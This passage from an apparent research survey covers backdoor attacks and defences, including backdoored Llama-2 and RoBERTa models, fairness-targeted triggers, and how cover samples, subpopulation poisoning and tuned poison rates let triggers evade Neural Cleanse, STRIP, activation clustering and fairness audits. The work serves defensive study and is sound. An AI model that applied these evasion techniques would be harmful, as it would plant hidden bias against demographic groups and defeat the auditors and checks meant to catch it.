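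Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\ell$ is again the classification loss. The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second penalises the model whenever the trigger changes a correct answer. In effect, the defender trains on cover samples, which attackers also use to limit a trigger to one group.

Removal can fail if the estimated trigger is wrong. If trigger inversion finds a wing-like shape instead of the real patch, as it sometimes did in the aeroplane example, the model learns to ignore the wing and the backdoor may remain. The result also depends on which clean examples the defender uses. With a group-conditioned trigger, the model already classifies most triggered inputs from the non-target group correctly, so the second term has little to correct on them. Only examples from the target group would do much to weaken the backdoor, and the defender may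 have few of them.

I-BAU, a method from 2022, needs no separate detector. It alternates between searching for a single small change that causes errors on many clean inputs and training the model to resist that change. The method still assumes that one change works on many inputs.

### CROW: keeping a language model's layers consistent

Unlearning is hard to apply to chatbots because trigger inversion does not suit them. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) works on the model's internal activations instead. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In a clean model, hidden states change fairly smoothly from layer to layer. In a backdoored version of Meta's Llama-2, Min and colleagues found abrupt changes in the early and middle layers when the trigger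 was present.

Their consistency loss measures these changes:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

$H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers and $T$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, so a perfectly smooth model would have a loss of zero.

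The defender has no triggered text on which to reduce this loss, so CROW creates a substitute. For each clean example, it shifts the input embeddings $H^{(0)}$ slightly in the direction that makes the consistency loss larger, and then recomputes the loss:

$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}L_{\text{cons}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{cons}}$$

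The constant $\epsilon$ sets the size of the shift. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, $L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{cons}}$ is the consistency loss on the shifted input, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Fine-tuning lowers the combined loss.

Min and colleagues argue that a trigger works because a small disturbance at the input grows as it passes through the layers. Over 32 layers, a disturbance that grew by 20% per layer would end up about 340 times larger, while one that grew by 2% per layer would less than double. This argument assumes that each layer is roughly linear, so the main evidence for CROW is experimental.

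To use CROW, the defender needs the model's parameters and 100 clean examples, but not the trigger or a second model. Each run took less than four minutes on one graphics card. In one set of tests, Min and colleagues planted five different backdoors in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 so that it refused to answer triggered prompts. The average attack success rate was 90.12% without a defence, 62.97% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples and 7.00% after CROW. With a smaller Llama-2, fine-tuning raised the success rate of one backdoor from 94.50% to 98.45%.

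Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but their results include 19.63% for a backdoor with one trigger word and 25.00% for one that combines three trigger phrases. The right value of $\alpha$ also depends on the attack. They used 5.5 against backdoors that changed the tone of answers or inserted code, and 11 against those that caused refusals. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim can't choose $\alpha$ this way, and in a test on a code-writing model, higher values made the answers less helpful.

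A backdoor that hardly disturbs the hidden states would leave CROW little to correct. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method might build such a backdoor, but they did not test this. All the triggers they used were fixed words or phrases, such as "BadMagic".

### CleanGen: checking each token against another model

CleanGen does not repair the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare its output, token by token, with that of a reference model while it writes. The backdoored model gives unusually high probabilities to the attacker's text once the trigger appears, and a model without that backdoor does not. For each token $x_t$, CleanGen computes a suspicion score:

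$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

$P$ is the token's probability under the suspect model and $P^{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, both given the text so far. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there. For example, a token with probability 0.9 under the suspect model and 0.03 under the reference model scores 30, so CleanGen replaces it. If the reference probability were 0.6 instead, the score would be 1.5 and the token would stay.

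The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, but it must split text into the same tokens. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a public model on 2,000 examples. Across five backdoors, the attack success rate fell from 20–77% to at most 3%. Answers to ordinary questions stayed about as helpful, and generating them took 1.3 times as long on average. When the reference model had a backdoor from a different attacker, the attack success rate was still at most 5%. The method fails if both models share a backdoor, which could happen if their makers trained them on the same poisoned public dataset.

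The threshold also makes CleanGen miss attacker outputs that are plausible under the reference model. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token can score 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 5% or less. Suppose a language model moderates comments by answering "toxic" or "harmless", and the reference model gives the wrong answer a 10% probability. The score is then at most 10, so CleanGen misses the error.

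Min and colleagues also tested CleanGen. It stopped all five of their backdoors that changed the tone of answers, but those that caused refusals still had attack success rates as high as 67%. Min and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but CleanGen may have struggled because a refusal is also a plausible answer to many prompts.

### How researchers score a removal

Researchers usually test a defence by measuring attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after applying it. Attack success rate should fall close to zero, and clean accuracy should barely change. For chatbots, researchers often replace clean accuracy with a helpfulness score, such as the grade another language model gives the answers. Each number is normally an average over all the test inputs.

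Averages can hide a group-conditioned trigger. In the skin-image case, the attack success rate was 93.56% for the target group and 12.35% for everyone else. If the target group made up a tenth of the test images, the average before any defence would be about 20%. A removal method that cut the two rates to 50% and 2% would bring the average down to 6.8%, which looks like a success, yet the trigger would still work on half of the target group. Overall clean accuracy can also hide damage to this group, because a removal method that lowered the group's accuracy by 15 points would lower the overall figure by only 1.5 points.

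### What 183 defence papers measured

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers test backdoor defences, based on an analysis of 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

Papers often omit attack success rate or clean accuracy, the two standard measures. They report attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%. They report running time for about 5%. Some of the defences only detect backdoors, so other measures may suit them better. Most papers also don't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, which a defender would need to know before using it as a precaution.

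Defences are mostly tested on small images. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of defences use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% use only these datasets. About 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Text has become more common since 2022, but most tests still use images.

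The most common attacks are BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Blended overlays a faint image on the whole picture. None of the five most-used attacks is newer than 2021. Only 58% of the defences are tested against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with more than a dozen defences and four network designs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 2025 method called AIBD cut attack success to 0.1% or less when the attacker had poisoned up to 1% of the data, but it also cut clean accuracy to about 3%. With I-BAU, attack success was about 25% and clean accuracy was about 40%. Accuracy with I-BAU was also about 40% when the model had no backdoor, compared with 72% to 91% for undefended models.

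On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift combined high accuracy with almost no attack success. It selects clean training data before training begins, so it can't help someone who has only a finished model. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they say probably made several methods perform worse than they could have.

The review mentions no defence paper that reports results by demographic group, and none of the metrics it names measures fairness. The ten most common include attack success rate, clean accuracy, detection accuracy and running time. Such papers may still exist, because group results are not among the details that Abad and colleagues say they recorded for each paper, and they put rarely used metrics into an "Other" category without listing them.

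## Would a drop in accuracy give the attack away?

Measuring accuracy on clean inputs is the easiest check for a defender to run, but it rarely reveals a backdoor, whether ordinary or fairness-targeted. Luo and Shu suggest that ordinary backdoors are easier to catch this way. They write that most backdoor research concerns attacks with "visible accuracy drops that are relatively easy to detect", while strong overall performance masks fairness violations. They tested only fairness-targeted attacks and give no measurements for ordinary backdoors.

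The claim also conflicts with the attacker's need for high accuracy on clean inputs. Jagielski and colleagues call any loss of accuracy that a backdoor causes on these inputs collateral damage, which the attacker tries to avoid.

### Three attacks on the same comments

Xue and colleagues compared three attacks on RoBERTa, a text model they trained to sort online comments from the Jigsaw dataset into toxic and harmless. Each attack poisoned the training data at the same 15% ratio. RIPPLES, which Kurita, Michel and Neubig published in 2020, is an ordinary backdoor triggered by rare words. BadFair is Xue and colleagues' own group-conditioned attack, with comments about Jewish people as the target group. SBPA is their name for the always-on attack of Jagielski and colleagues. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

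| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean bias | Attack success, target group | Attack success, non-target group | Triggered bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 89.3 | 2.67 | – | – | – |
| RIPPLES (ordinary backdoor) | 88.7 | 3.87 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.42 |
| BadFair (group-conditioned trigger) | 88.4 | 3.15 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| SBPA (always-on) | 71.2 | 75.8 | – | – | – |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points with the ordinary backdoor and by 0.9 with BadFair. The difference is about 29 of the 9,732 test comments, and it is unclear which attack lowers accuracy more. Elsewhere in the paper, Xue and colleagues report an ordinary backdoor with exactly the same attack success rates and triggered bias as RIPPLES but a clean accuracy of 88.1%, slightly below BadFair's. They had little reason to overstate a rival attack's accuracy, so the high accuracy of RIPPLES is fairly good evidence against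 the claim, though it comes from only one dataset and one model.

Only SBPA caused an obvious drop in accuracy. Xue and colleagues put the loss at 16.3% in their text, but their results table shows a fall from 89.3% to 71.2%, which is 18.1 percentage points, or 20.3% in relative terms.

### How a small group disappears in the average

Some defences do depend on accuracy. A buyer may run an acceptance test and reject any model below a set level. A team that collects training data may train with and without each new batch and discard batches that lower accuracy on a trusted test set. In federated learning, where many parties train one model together, a server can screen their updates in a similar way. These checks suit availability poisoning. A simple formula shows why they miss other attacks:

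$$\text{overall loss} = p \times q \times d$$

Here $p$ is the share of test inputs that belong to the people the attack covers, $q$ is the share of those inputs on which the attack is active, and $d$ is the accuracy lost on the active ones. An ordinary backdoor covers everyone, so $p$ is 1. Always-on poisoning needs no trigger, so $q$ is 1. On a test set without triggers, $q$ is 0 for every backdoor, so the expected loss is zero, apart from side effects like those of RIPPLES and BadFair.

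Always-on poisoning lowers measured accuracy, but the drop depends heavily on the size of the group. If a group makes up 5% of the data and loses 20 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 20, or one point. The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. The last column shows the most accuracy a group could lose without lowering overall accuracy by more than one point.

| Group's share of the data | Overall loss if the group loses 20 points | Group loss hidden by a one-point tolerance |
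|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 20 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 |
| 25% | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |

A one-point drop is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 test inputs and a true accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 1.3 points. But the 5% group contributes 100 of those inputs, and its errors would rise from about 10 to about 30, which anyone counting them separately would notice.

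The formula also helps explain SBPA's large drop on Jigsaw. If the other comments kept roughly their original accuracy, a 75.8-point gap and an 18.1-point overall loss imply that the target group made up about a quarter of the test set. With a target group of 5%, the same gap would have lowered overall accuracy by less than four points.

Luo and Shu's claim is closer to the truth once someone uses the trigger. Suppose a compromised camera adds the patch to every photograph, and the trigger lowers accuracy by 60 points for the people it affects. An ordinary backdoor would then lower overall accuracy by 60 points, while one that harms only 5% of patients would lower it by three. A clinic that compared predictions with later diagnoses would quickly notice the ordinary backdoor. But an acceptance test takes place before anyone uses the trigger.

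### Poisoning a small group without a trigger

Jagielski and colleagues show how little an always-on attack can change overall accuracy when the targeted group is small. They sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into 100 clusters of similar images and attacked each cluster by adding one mislabelled example for every image in it. Accuracy fell by an average of 61.6 points in the five most damaged clusters and by about 1.3 points on all other images. Each of these five clusters made up roughly 0.7% of the training data, so its own errors would have lowered overall accuracy by less than half a point. These are the attacker's best results, because the five clusters were selected for high damage.

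Some targets were demographic groups. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% on census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On face photographs, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band fell from 100% to 60%. This fall was the same at all three levels of poisoning, which suggests that the group had very few test images.

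Jagielski and colleagues then tested defences against the face attacks. TRIM trains a model, sets aside the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and repeats. SEVER works similarly but removes examples with unusual gradients. The researchers gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples to remove, which a real defender would not know. The table shows how many points of accuracy the four most damaged clusters lost at the highest level of poisoning.

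| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired the two worst cases but did little or nothing for the others. One reason is that a small group can end up with more false labels than true ones. The model then learns the false labels, so the correctly labelled examples get the highest loss and TRIM deletes them. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented dataset in which 30 poisoned points outnumber a group of 20 clean ones.

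The two training-data filters designed for backdoors did no better. On the face data, activation clustering found every poisoned example but also removed a quarter of the training set. The target group's loss fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points, and accuracy elsewhere dropped by 3.8 points. On film reviews, spectral signatures deleted 15% of the data and caught 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than the 15% expected from random deletion. Both filters rely on unusual activations, but the poisoned examples here were ordinary members of the group with the wrong label and no trigger to set them apart.

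### Can any automatic defence work?

For some kinds of learner, Jagielski and colleagues prove that no purely automatic defence can work. They assume that the data falls into $k$ separate subpopulations and that the learner gives each one a single label, using only the labels found inside it. The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker picks the smallest subpopulation. With $n$ training examples in total, it has at most $n/k$ of them.
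2. The attacker adds a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label.
3. True and false labels are now equally common, and nothing in the data shows which are true, so the learner cannot reliably recover the original answer.

If there are $n$ training examples and the smallest subpopulation makes up a share $w$ of the population, fewer than $2wn$ poisoned examples are enough, with probability at least $1-e^{-wn/2}$. For example, with 1,000 training examples, five subpopulations and a smallest share of 1%, fewer than 20 poisoned examples are enough with probability at least 99.3%. The cruder limit of $n/k$, where $k$ is the number of subpopulations, gives 200.

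Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the proof. Real neural networks may not decide group by group. In the experiments, no subpopulation fell to 0% accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for every member. The proof also covers only defences without human input. People who carefully label a varied set of test examples add information that the attacker has not corrupted, and they can use it to measure each group's accuracy if they know which groups to check.

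### A radiology model that misses more pneumonia

A group check can still fail if it uses the wrong measure. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They relabelled a share of one demographic group's positive training images, from 5% to 100%, as "no finding". They repeated this for 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and left the test images untouched.

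The attack made the model miss more pneumonia in the targeted group. Patients aged 20 or under, whose X-rays made up about 6% of the training images, were the most vulnerable age group. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed 75% of this group's positive labels, the miss rate for the group rose significantly, but the model's overall performance did not change significantly. When the attack targeted women, the harm also appeared on X-rays from two other collections.

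AUROC, a common performance measure, did not reveal the attack. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For the young patients it did not change significantly, even though the miss rate did. This is probably because the poisoned model lowered the scores of sick and healthy young patients together. Their ranking would then stay much the same, but more sick patients would fall below the threshold for a positive result.

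Comparing miss rates between groups could also fail to reveal the attack. The young patients' miss rate was still 4 points below the overall rate when half of the positive labels were changed, but 5 points above it when three-quarters were. Neither difference was statistically significant. An attacker who changed a share between these two could leave the group with about the same miss rate as everyone else, and the model would look fair. The harm would show only if the group's miss rate were compared with its rate under a trusted model.

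"Undetectable" in the paper's subtitle therefore means that particular checks fail to detect the attack. Kulkarni and colleagues detected the damage themselves by measuring miss rates on correctly labelled images. They did not test any defences. Some groups were also too small for firm conclusions. The test set had 415 images of patients aged 20 or under but only 50 of patients over 80, so they left the oldest group out of the main results.

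### Fairness audits on clean data

Xue and colleagues audited their Jigsaw models for fairness using ordinary test comments. Besides clean bias, they calculated the statistical parity difference (the gap in positive labels) and the equal opportunity difference (the gap in true positives).

| Model | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Clean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not poisoned | 14.3 | 7.43 | 2.67 |
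| BadFair | 18.5 | 8.21 | 3.15 |
| SBPA | 35.2 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The audit exposes SBPA on every measure because the attack's harm appears on ordinary inputs. BadFair stays close to the unpoisoned model, although its statistical parity difference is 4.2 points higher. An auditor with an unpoisoned copy of the model might question that increase, but a customer who downloads a finished model has no unpoisoned copy to compare it with. The ordinary backdoor would probably pass the audit as well, since RIPPLES had a clean bias of only 3.87 points.

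More test data would not solve this problem, because ordinary inputs lack the trigger. The auditor would need the trigger to measure the bias it causes, and trigger inversion often fails to recover a trigger that works on only one group.

A model with a fairness-targeted backdoor can still show noticeable bias on clean inputs. In Luo and Shu's tests of three such attacks on the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, clean accuracy differed between groups by 8.3 to 9.3 points before any further training. Luo and Shu describe a 5.7-point gap as large enough for an audit to flag, so by that standard an auditor would have questioned all three models at release. In the model with their own attack, the gap would also have pointed the auditor to the wrong group, because clean accuracy was 83.93% for women, the target group, and 75.58% for men. They did not report results for an unpoisoned model, so it is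 unclear whether the attacks caused these gaps or the data already contained them.

After two further rounds of training, the gap for Luo and Shu's attack fell to between 0.6 and 1.5 points in their main experiment. With DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model that handles images and text, the same attack still left a gap of 9.6 to 10.9 points.

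## Why can a trigger tied to one group escape detection?

The main weakness of accuracy checks and fairness audits is that they depend on the trigger appearing in the test data. Trigger inversion avoids this by searching for the trigger. But it searches for one small change that moves nearly all inputs into a class, whereas a group-conditioned trigger mostly moves members of one group, so the search can miss it.

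### What the search needs

Neural Cleanse, a search designed by Wang and colleagues, must find a trigger that moves more than 99% of the defender's clean images into the candidate class. A trigger that works on only one group cannot meet this standard, though an ordinary trigger can.

Suppose a defender has 200 skin images, half from the target group, and the attack by Zheng and colleagues works as well as it did for ResNet-18 on Fitzpatrick17k.

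| Group | Images | Attack success rate | Images moved to the malignant class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | 93.56% | 94 |
| Non-target | 100 | 12.35% | 12 |
| Both | 200 | 53% | 106 |

The search has to move at least 199 of the 200 images, and the attacker's trigger moves only 106. The search would then probably go as follows:

1. A small patch that resembles the trigger moves most of the target group's images.
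2. The other 94 images, 88 of them from the non-target group, still have a high loss, so the search keeps changing the patch.
3. The size penalty falls and the patch grows. On the remaining images it has no shortcut to use, so it must outweigh the rest of the picture, as it would in a clean model.
4. The malignant class ends up with a mask about as large as those of the other classes.

The outlier test then finds no outlier. In the earlier ten-class example, class A had a mask size of 20 and an anomaly index of 4.64. If moving the non-target group as well had required a mask of 60, the index would have been 1.26, below the threshold of 2. The test would miss class A once its mask size exceeded about 51.

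The 53% is typical of these attacks. Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues report 15 combinations of dataset and model in their main results. In all of them, the trigger would work on between 46% and 60% of inputs if the groups were equal in size. The share is lower when the target group is smaller. Skin types 4 to 6 make up about 31% of the labelled images in Fitzpatrick17k, and the target group excludes type 4, so the trigger would work on less than 37% of a representative sample.

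A defender could accept a lower success level, such as 50%. The real trigger would then meet it in the 200-image example, but the masks for clean classes would shrink too, because the search could ignore the hardest half of the images. Wang and colleagues found that the exact level hardly matters, but they were studying ordinary backdoors. The defender would also have to guess the target group's size.

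In Wang and colleagues' tests, the triggers recovered by the search worked slightly better than the attacker's own, and in two models they were far smaller. A search could therefore find a pattern that activates a group-conditioned backdoor in more people than the attacker intended, so evasion is likely on the arithmetic but not proven.

### Text triggers

The same problem affects PICCOLO and DBS, which search for trigger words using a small batch of sentences. Xue and colleagues gave both methods 20 clean comments per class. Suppose five of the 20 toxic comments are about Jewish people, the target group. BadFair's trigger would flip four or five of those and about three of the other 15, roughly eight in total. An ordinary trigger would flip nearly all 20. The right words would therefore give the search a much weaker signal, and some unrelated words might do about as well.

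Xue and colleagues give two reasons why BadFair evades these methods. First, the trigger works only in the target group, which they say undermines the assumption that triggered and clean inputs are linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide their internal representations. Second, the defender doesn't know which group to search. Both methods did little better than guessing against BadFair. This fits their explanation, but the experiment didn't test the two reasons separately.

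### How cover samples tie the trigger to a group

In practice, a trigger added only to examples from the target group works on everyone, so it isn't group-conditioned. Xue et al. and Zheng et al. showed this by building their attacks in stages. The table gives attack success rates and triggered bias, in percentages or percentage points, for RoBERTa on the Jigsaw comments and ResNet-18 on the FairFace photographs.

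| Poisoned training data | Comments, target group | Comments, non-target group | Comments, triggered bias | Faces, target group | Faces, non-target group | Faces, triggered bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.42 | 99.92 | 99.67 | 0.95 |
| Trigger on target group only | 97.6 | 97.4 | 1.50 | 99.62 | 98.88 | 1.22 |
| With cover samples | 79.5 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 90.38 | 35.34 | 38.69 |
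| With cover samples and an adjusted trigger | 91.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 | 97.13 | 22.06 | 49.63 |

In the second row, every training example with the trigger has the target label, so the model can predict that label from the trigger alone, without using the person's group. Cover samples prevent this by pairing the same trigger with correct labels on examples from other groups. To fit the data, the model must then combine the trigger with signs of the group, such as skin tone or the words of a comment.

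The combined rule is harder to learn. On comments, cover samples cut the attack's success rate in the target group from 97.6% to 79.5%. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker connection between the trigger and the target class. They recovered most of the loss by adjusting the trigger, as did Zheng and colleagues.

The weaker connection also makes inversion harder. With equal groups, the trigger in the second row works on 97.5% of comments and 99.3% of faces, so Neural Cleanse or PICCOLO would probably treat it like an ordinary backdoor. After the attacker adds cover samples, it works on 52% of comments and 63% of faces. Neither paper reports running a detector on the intermediate stages, so the only evidence that cover samples help the trigger evade detection is this reasoning and tests of a similar kind of backdoor.

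### The precedent of source-specific backdoors

A source-specific backdoor is similar. In a face-recognition system, for example, its trigger might make the model identify one employee as the chief executive but have no effect when anyone else wears it.

Wang and colleagues call such backdoors "partial" and note that an attacker might deliberately limit a trigger to avoid detection. They expect their standard method to struggle with partial backdoors, and they tested only one, searching each pair of classes separately.

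Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Demon in the Variant*. They first poisoned a 43-class traffic-sign model in the ordinary way, but took all the triggered images from one class. These images made up only 0.5% of the training data. The trigger worked on 99.6% of images from that class and 54.6% of images from all classes. It also worked on 98.7% of images that showed it on a meaningless background, so the model was responding largely to the trigger alone.

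Cover samples from other classes equal to 0.1% of the training data, alongside 2% mislabelled images, were enough to limit the trigger mostly to the source class. The trigger worked on 97.0% of images from that class and 12.1% of images from other classes. With 1% cover samples, the figure for other classes fell to 4.7%.

Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,376 traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors. It flagged the target class in 89 of them (6.5%), only slightly more often than it flagged clean classes (3,096 of 57,792, or 5.4%). They compared other detectors by setting each threshold to catch 95% of attacks and measuring false alarms, the percentage of clean classes, images or models flagged, depending on the detector.

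| Detector | Flags | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | classes | 9.4 | 95.3 | 5.36 | 92.5 |
| Activation clustering | classes | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 21.1 |
| STRIP | images | 1.82 | 75.4 | 0 | 21.6 |
| SentiNet | images | 0.08 | 82.6 | 0 | 85.9 |
| ABS | models | – | – | – | 64.3 |

Random guessing would produce about 95% false alarms at this setting. The table has no comparable figure for ABS, but all the other detectors did well on ordinary backdoors and far worse on source-specific ones.

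SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most influences the model's answer, pastes it onto other images and counts how many change class. Tang and colleagues assumed, in its favour, that the defender had already found the exact trigger. It still failed, because the trigger did little when pasted onto images from other classes. For the same reason, a defender who correctly guessed a group-conditioned trigger could dismiss it after testing it on people outside that group.

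Tang and colleagues were introducing their own detector, so they had a reason to show the others failing. They used the original code for Neural Cleanse and STRIP but wrote their own version of activation clustering. The difference in results between ordinary and source-specific backdoors is too large for modest errors in their set-up to explain.

### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on poisoned and honest examples having clearly different activations. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes an attack designed to break this assumption. The attack adds the trigger to some training images and leaves a random portion of them with their correct labels. The correctly labelled images serve the same purpose as cover samples, although they don't limit the trigger to any group.

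With a group-conditioned trigger, the model has to use signs of the group as well as the trigger. The activations of poisoned examples should therefore depend more on the person in the image, and less on the trigger, than in an ordinary backdoor. Tang and colleagues observed a similar change with source-specific triggers. When they plotted the two main directions of variation, poisoned and honest examples formed separate clusters under the ordinary attack but overlapped under the source-specific one.

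They also state that spectral signatures fail, but omit the result for lack of space. They reason that the method is a special case of activation clustering. The two methods use the same kind of activations but score them differently, so if one fails, the other won't necessarily fail too.

Natural groups also make it harder to detect poisoning by clustering. A clean class contains both men and women, or patients with light and dark skin, so its two clusters might reflect demographic groups rather than poisoning. In a face-recognition dataset, Tang and colleagues found that classes containing both baby and adult photographs of the same person looked more suspicious than other clean classes, though much less so than poisoned ones.

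Group-conditioned poisoning can still leave many examples for a filter to find. Zheng and colleagues usually poisoned 15% of the target group. With five classes of equal size, and half of each class in the target group, mislabelled examples would make up about 23% of the examples with the target label. Under the sufficient condition that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures, the average activations of poisoned and honest examples would then have to be at least 5.1σ apart, compared with 7.7σ when 10% of the label is poisoned. Because the poisoned examples are not rare, the attacker needs their activations to overlap with those of honest examples to evade the filter.

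### Checking inputs and pruning neurons

STRIP relies on a trigger still working when the image is blended with others, but a group-conditioned trigger works only if the person's group also remains recognisable. Blending a photograph of a woman with one of a man can make her gender harder to recognise, so the model becomes less certain, as it would with a clean image.

Tang and colleagues tested this idea with source-specific triggers. When they blended each image only with images from the source class, the false alarms in the table fell from 75.4% to 54.2% for traffic signs and from 21.6% to 11.3% for CIFAR-10. A real defender wouldn't know which class to blend with. The effect of blending on group-conditioned triggers is still an inference, since neither Zheng and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues report a STRIP test.

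ABS stimulates one neuron at a time, but a rule that combines a trigger with signs of a group or class may be spread over several neurons, each with a smaller effect. This would explain why ABS did badly in Tang and colleagues' test. Zheng and colleagues say that ABS and Neural Cleanse struggle with their attack, but the only detector they report testing is a modified version of Neural Cleanse.

Fine-pruning may fail to remove a group-conditioned backdoor if the backdoor uses neurons that also recognise skin tone or gender, because those neurons are active on ordinary images of the target group. This is an inference from how fine-pruning works. Luo and Shu report that fine-pruning and spectral signatures reduced the triggered bias of their group-conditioned attack without removing it. Their result is consistent with the inference but doesn't show which neurons were responsible.

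A defender can instead prune the neurons that respond most strongly to a recovered trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this on an ordinary backdoor in a face-recognition model, where the recovered trigger differed from the attacker's. After they pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded.

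### A group is not a class

Group-conditioned triggers may be easier to detect than the evidence from source-specific backdoors suggests. In Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign models, a trigger worked on 98.0% of one class and 4.7% of the others, so it would move only about 7% of all images if the 43 classes were the same size. The trigger in the 200-image example moves 53%.

That difference affects how well Neural Cleanse works. Tang and colleagues ran it on five models whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. The recovered mask shrank as the share rose, and at 50% it was smaller than the masks of at least three-quarters of the clean classes. They call that an outlier, a looser standard than an anomaly index above 2. These triggers were not source-specific, so the models had not learned from cover samples to ignore them on particular inputs. Even so, a trigger aimed at half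 of the population could be close to the point where Neural Cleanse starts to work, while one aimed at 5% of patients would be much further from it.

STRIP may also work better against a trigger tied to a group than against one tied to a class. If a defender blends an image with randomly chosen traffic signs, only about one in 43 of those signs will come from the source class. If the target group is half of the population, about half of the blended images will contain another member of it, and the trigger may keep working on them.

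Groups may also be harder for a model to separate than classes. A traffic sign model is trained to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign, but telling women from men does little to help a model estimate age. This may be why the trigger worked on 98.88% of images of men when Zheng and colleagues poisoned only images of women, while poisoning one class of traffic signs made a trigger work on only about half of all images. The comparison is loose, because the images of women came from several age classes, and Tang and colleagues found that poisoning more classes also makes the trigger work on more images, reaching 95.8% when they poisoned ten classes.

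Even with cover samples, group-conditioned triggers seem to leak more. They worked on about 22% of the non-target group in both the comment and face experiments, compared with 4.7% of other classes in the traffic-sign experiment. Some of the 22% for faces are correct answers, because the target class was children under ten and some of the men's images show boys of that age. Leakage helps the defender, and it rose to 42.3% of the non-target group when Xue and colleagues poisoned 1% of the comments instead of 15%. The trigger then worked on 82.2% of the target group.

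### The trigger must leave a trace

The model has to treat triggered inputs from the two groups differently, so some part of it must represent that difference. Luo and Shu make this point about earlier attacks, arguing that a model can't apply the group condition reliably if its activations don't separate triggered inputs from the target and non-target groups, and that the backdoor fades as customers continue to train the model.

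Their attack therefore separates the two. For the non-target group, training keeps the activations of triggered and clean inputs alike. For the target group, it pushes the activations of triggered inputs away from those of clean ones and into a compact cluster. A defender who tried the right trigger on members of the non-target group would see almost no change inside the model. But activation clustering is designed to find compact clusters, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to last may make it easier to find. To see the cluster, the defender would need triggered inputs from the target group, which a customer who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

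Some traces of a backdoor might be visible in the model's weights, even without running any inputs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a statistic from the weights of language models and flags a model if its value exceeds the highest found in a set of clean models. The statistic flagged every backdoor in the paper, including those the researchers had tried to camouflage. This kind of test doesn't depend on how many inputs the trigger affects, so limiting the trigger to one group wouldn't defeat it the way it defeats trigger inversion.

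The test depends on suitable clean models for comparison. Two clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, caused false alarms by scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. The paper therefore recommends a normalised version of the statistic. On Qwen, one of the model families tested, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model. A group-conditioned backdoor might leave a weaker trace because it changes fewer outputs, or a stronger one because the model must learn a more complicated rule.

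### The defender's sample may favour one group

Trigger inversion uses only the inputs that the defender provides. If nearly all of them come from the target group, a group-conditioned trigger looks almost like an ordinary one, and the search may find it.

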